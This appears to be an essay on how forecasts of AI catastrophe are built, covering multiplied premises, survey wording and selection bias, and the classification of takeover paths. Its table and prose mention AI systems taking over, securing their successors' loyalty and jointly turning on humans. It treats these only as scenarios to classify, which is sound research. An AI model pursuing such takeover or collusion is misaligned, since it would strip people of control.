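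Yudkowsky has called one misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win can't by itself prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has overcome the first three obstacles is clearly stronger than he looked at the start and should have better than even odds at the fourth.

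People often fail to estimate each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If six premises each seem 50% likely when considered alone, multiplying them gives 1.6%. But if the truth of each premise makes the later ones more likely, the correct figures might be 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, and their product is 19%, about twelve times as high.

Most people also avoid probabilities close to 100%, because they sound arrogant. This does little harm to a single estimate, but the effect compounds when several estimates are multiplied together. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's figures, capped at 100%, raises his overall estimate from 5% to 13%.

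A list of premises can also omit other ways of reaching the same outcome. Soares argued in 2022 that disaster has many routes, while survival requires many things to go right. On that view, survival is the outcome to break into steps, and multiplying the probabilities of those steps would make survival look unlikely.

This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the low totals are wrong. Carlsmith's method uses conditional probabilities, and someone who actually estimates those avoids the first problem. Soares's version has the same weakness in reverse, because the things that have to go right are also correlated, and a person can make survival look as unlikely as they wish by adding requirements.

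It is safer to divide the argument into premises in several ways and check whether the resulting estimates agree. *AI Survival Stories* uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who gives every premise 50% would get 25% with these two premises and 1.6% with six. If a person's estimate changes that much with the number of premises, it reflects the format more than any view about AI.

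When comparing paths, estimating them by different methods is a bigger danger than arriving at a low total. Someone might multiply the probabilities of six premises for rapid power accumulation and get 5%, then guess 10% for gradual disempowerment without breaking it into premises, and conclude that the gradual path is twice as likely. The difference could come entirely from the method. Clarke and colleagues avoided this by having people divide one total among all the scenarios, but that approach depends on the list being complete, and "other scenarios" got the highest median.

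Question wording can affect estimates even when no probabilities are multiplied. In the survey of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts describes, the median estimate of extinction risk was 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and 5% when it asked about AI causing extinction in any way. The broader outcome should be at least as likely as the narrower one. Different people answered the two questions, but the pattern resembles Tversky and Kahneman's result about Poland, in which a stated cause made an event seem more probable.

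### Where one path ends and another begins

The paths also overlap, so forecasters who expect the same events can rank the paths differently. Imagine 100 futures in which humans lose control, divided as follows.

| What happens | Number |
|---|---|
| One company's systems take over soon after automating its research | 25 |
| One company's systems secure the loyalty of their successors early, then take over after years of deployment | 20 |
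| Many developers' systems come to run the economy, then turn on humans together | 25 |
| People lose their influence without any takeover | 15 |
| A few humans seize power using AI | 15 |

Rapid power accumulation leads broad deployment by 45 to 25 if the second row counts towards it, but trails if that row counts towards broad deployment. The race branch of *AI 2027* belongs in that row, so even the best-known scenario of a fast takeover doesn't clearly support either path.

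Classifying by date requires specifying which date is meant. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, from the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge. In *AI 2027* these are more than two years apart. The point of no return is better for deciding what to prevent, but it is much harder to identify, and people living through it might not notice.

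Terms such as "fast" and "slow" takeoff don't solve this. Larsen considers them unclear and wishes the debate depended on them less (*Thomas Larsen's Shortform*). In one of his definitions, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Economists can measure that, but a takeover that began inside a data centre could be over before output had changed much.

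The ranking in the 2021 survey depends on how the scenarios are grouped. On average, respondents gave "Superintelligence" 15–18%. They gave each of the two parts of *What failure looks like* about the same, so a single slow scenario combining them would have had 30–36%, about twice as much. One could equally combine part 2 with "Superintelligence", since both end with misaligned systems in control, and AI takeover would then lead by the same margin.

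One path can also lead into another. If people had already handed most decisions to AI, a later takeover would meet less resistance. A general who used AI to stage a coup might later discover that the systems had aims of their own. These losses of control would have two causes, so each path's share would depend on a convention about which cause to record.

### Who gets asked

Estimates also depend on who gives them. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which people in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. People who find the risk convincing are more likely to choose a job studying it, but people who study it also know the arguments better, so it isn't obvious which group to trust.

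Researchers who think the subject is silly may not reply to a survey about it. If half the researchers in a field were worried and 80% of them answered, but only 30% of the others did, about 73% of the answers would come from worried people. Clarke and colleagues had a good response rate for a survey of this kind, 56%, but they invited only people who already worked on AI risk or AI governance.

The direction of this bias is uncertain for the comparative claim. Many people entered AI safety after reading *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky and may still hold the view that persuaded them. Others built their careers on pointing out what that view omits. Researchers inside AI companies see automated research firsthand and might overrate it as a result, whereas political scientists see how slowly institutions move. Editors also affect which estimates from interviews and lectures get reported, since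 they are more likely to report a 10% chance of takeover within a year than a 1% chance within thirty.

The experts quoted most often also talk to one another. Christiano, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all became more worried in the same few weeks of November 2026, and all cited METR's assessment of one company. Their agreement should therefore count for much less than three independent findings.

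A new survey could avoid some of these problems by asking about events instead of named scenarios. Respondents would suppose that humans had lost control, then separately estimate the probability that the systems responsible came from one developer, that AI was already doing most of the economy's work at the point of no return, that the systems had aims their developers didn't intend, and that some humans were still giving them orders. Readers could then set their own boundaries between the paths and see whether the ranking changed.
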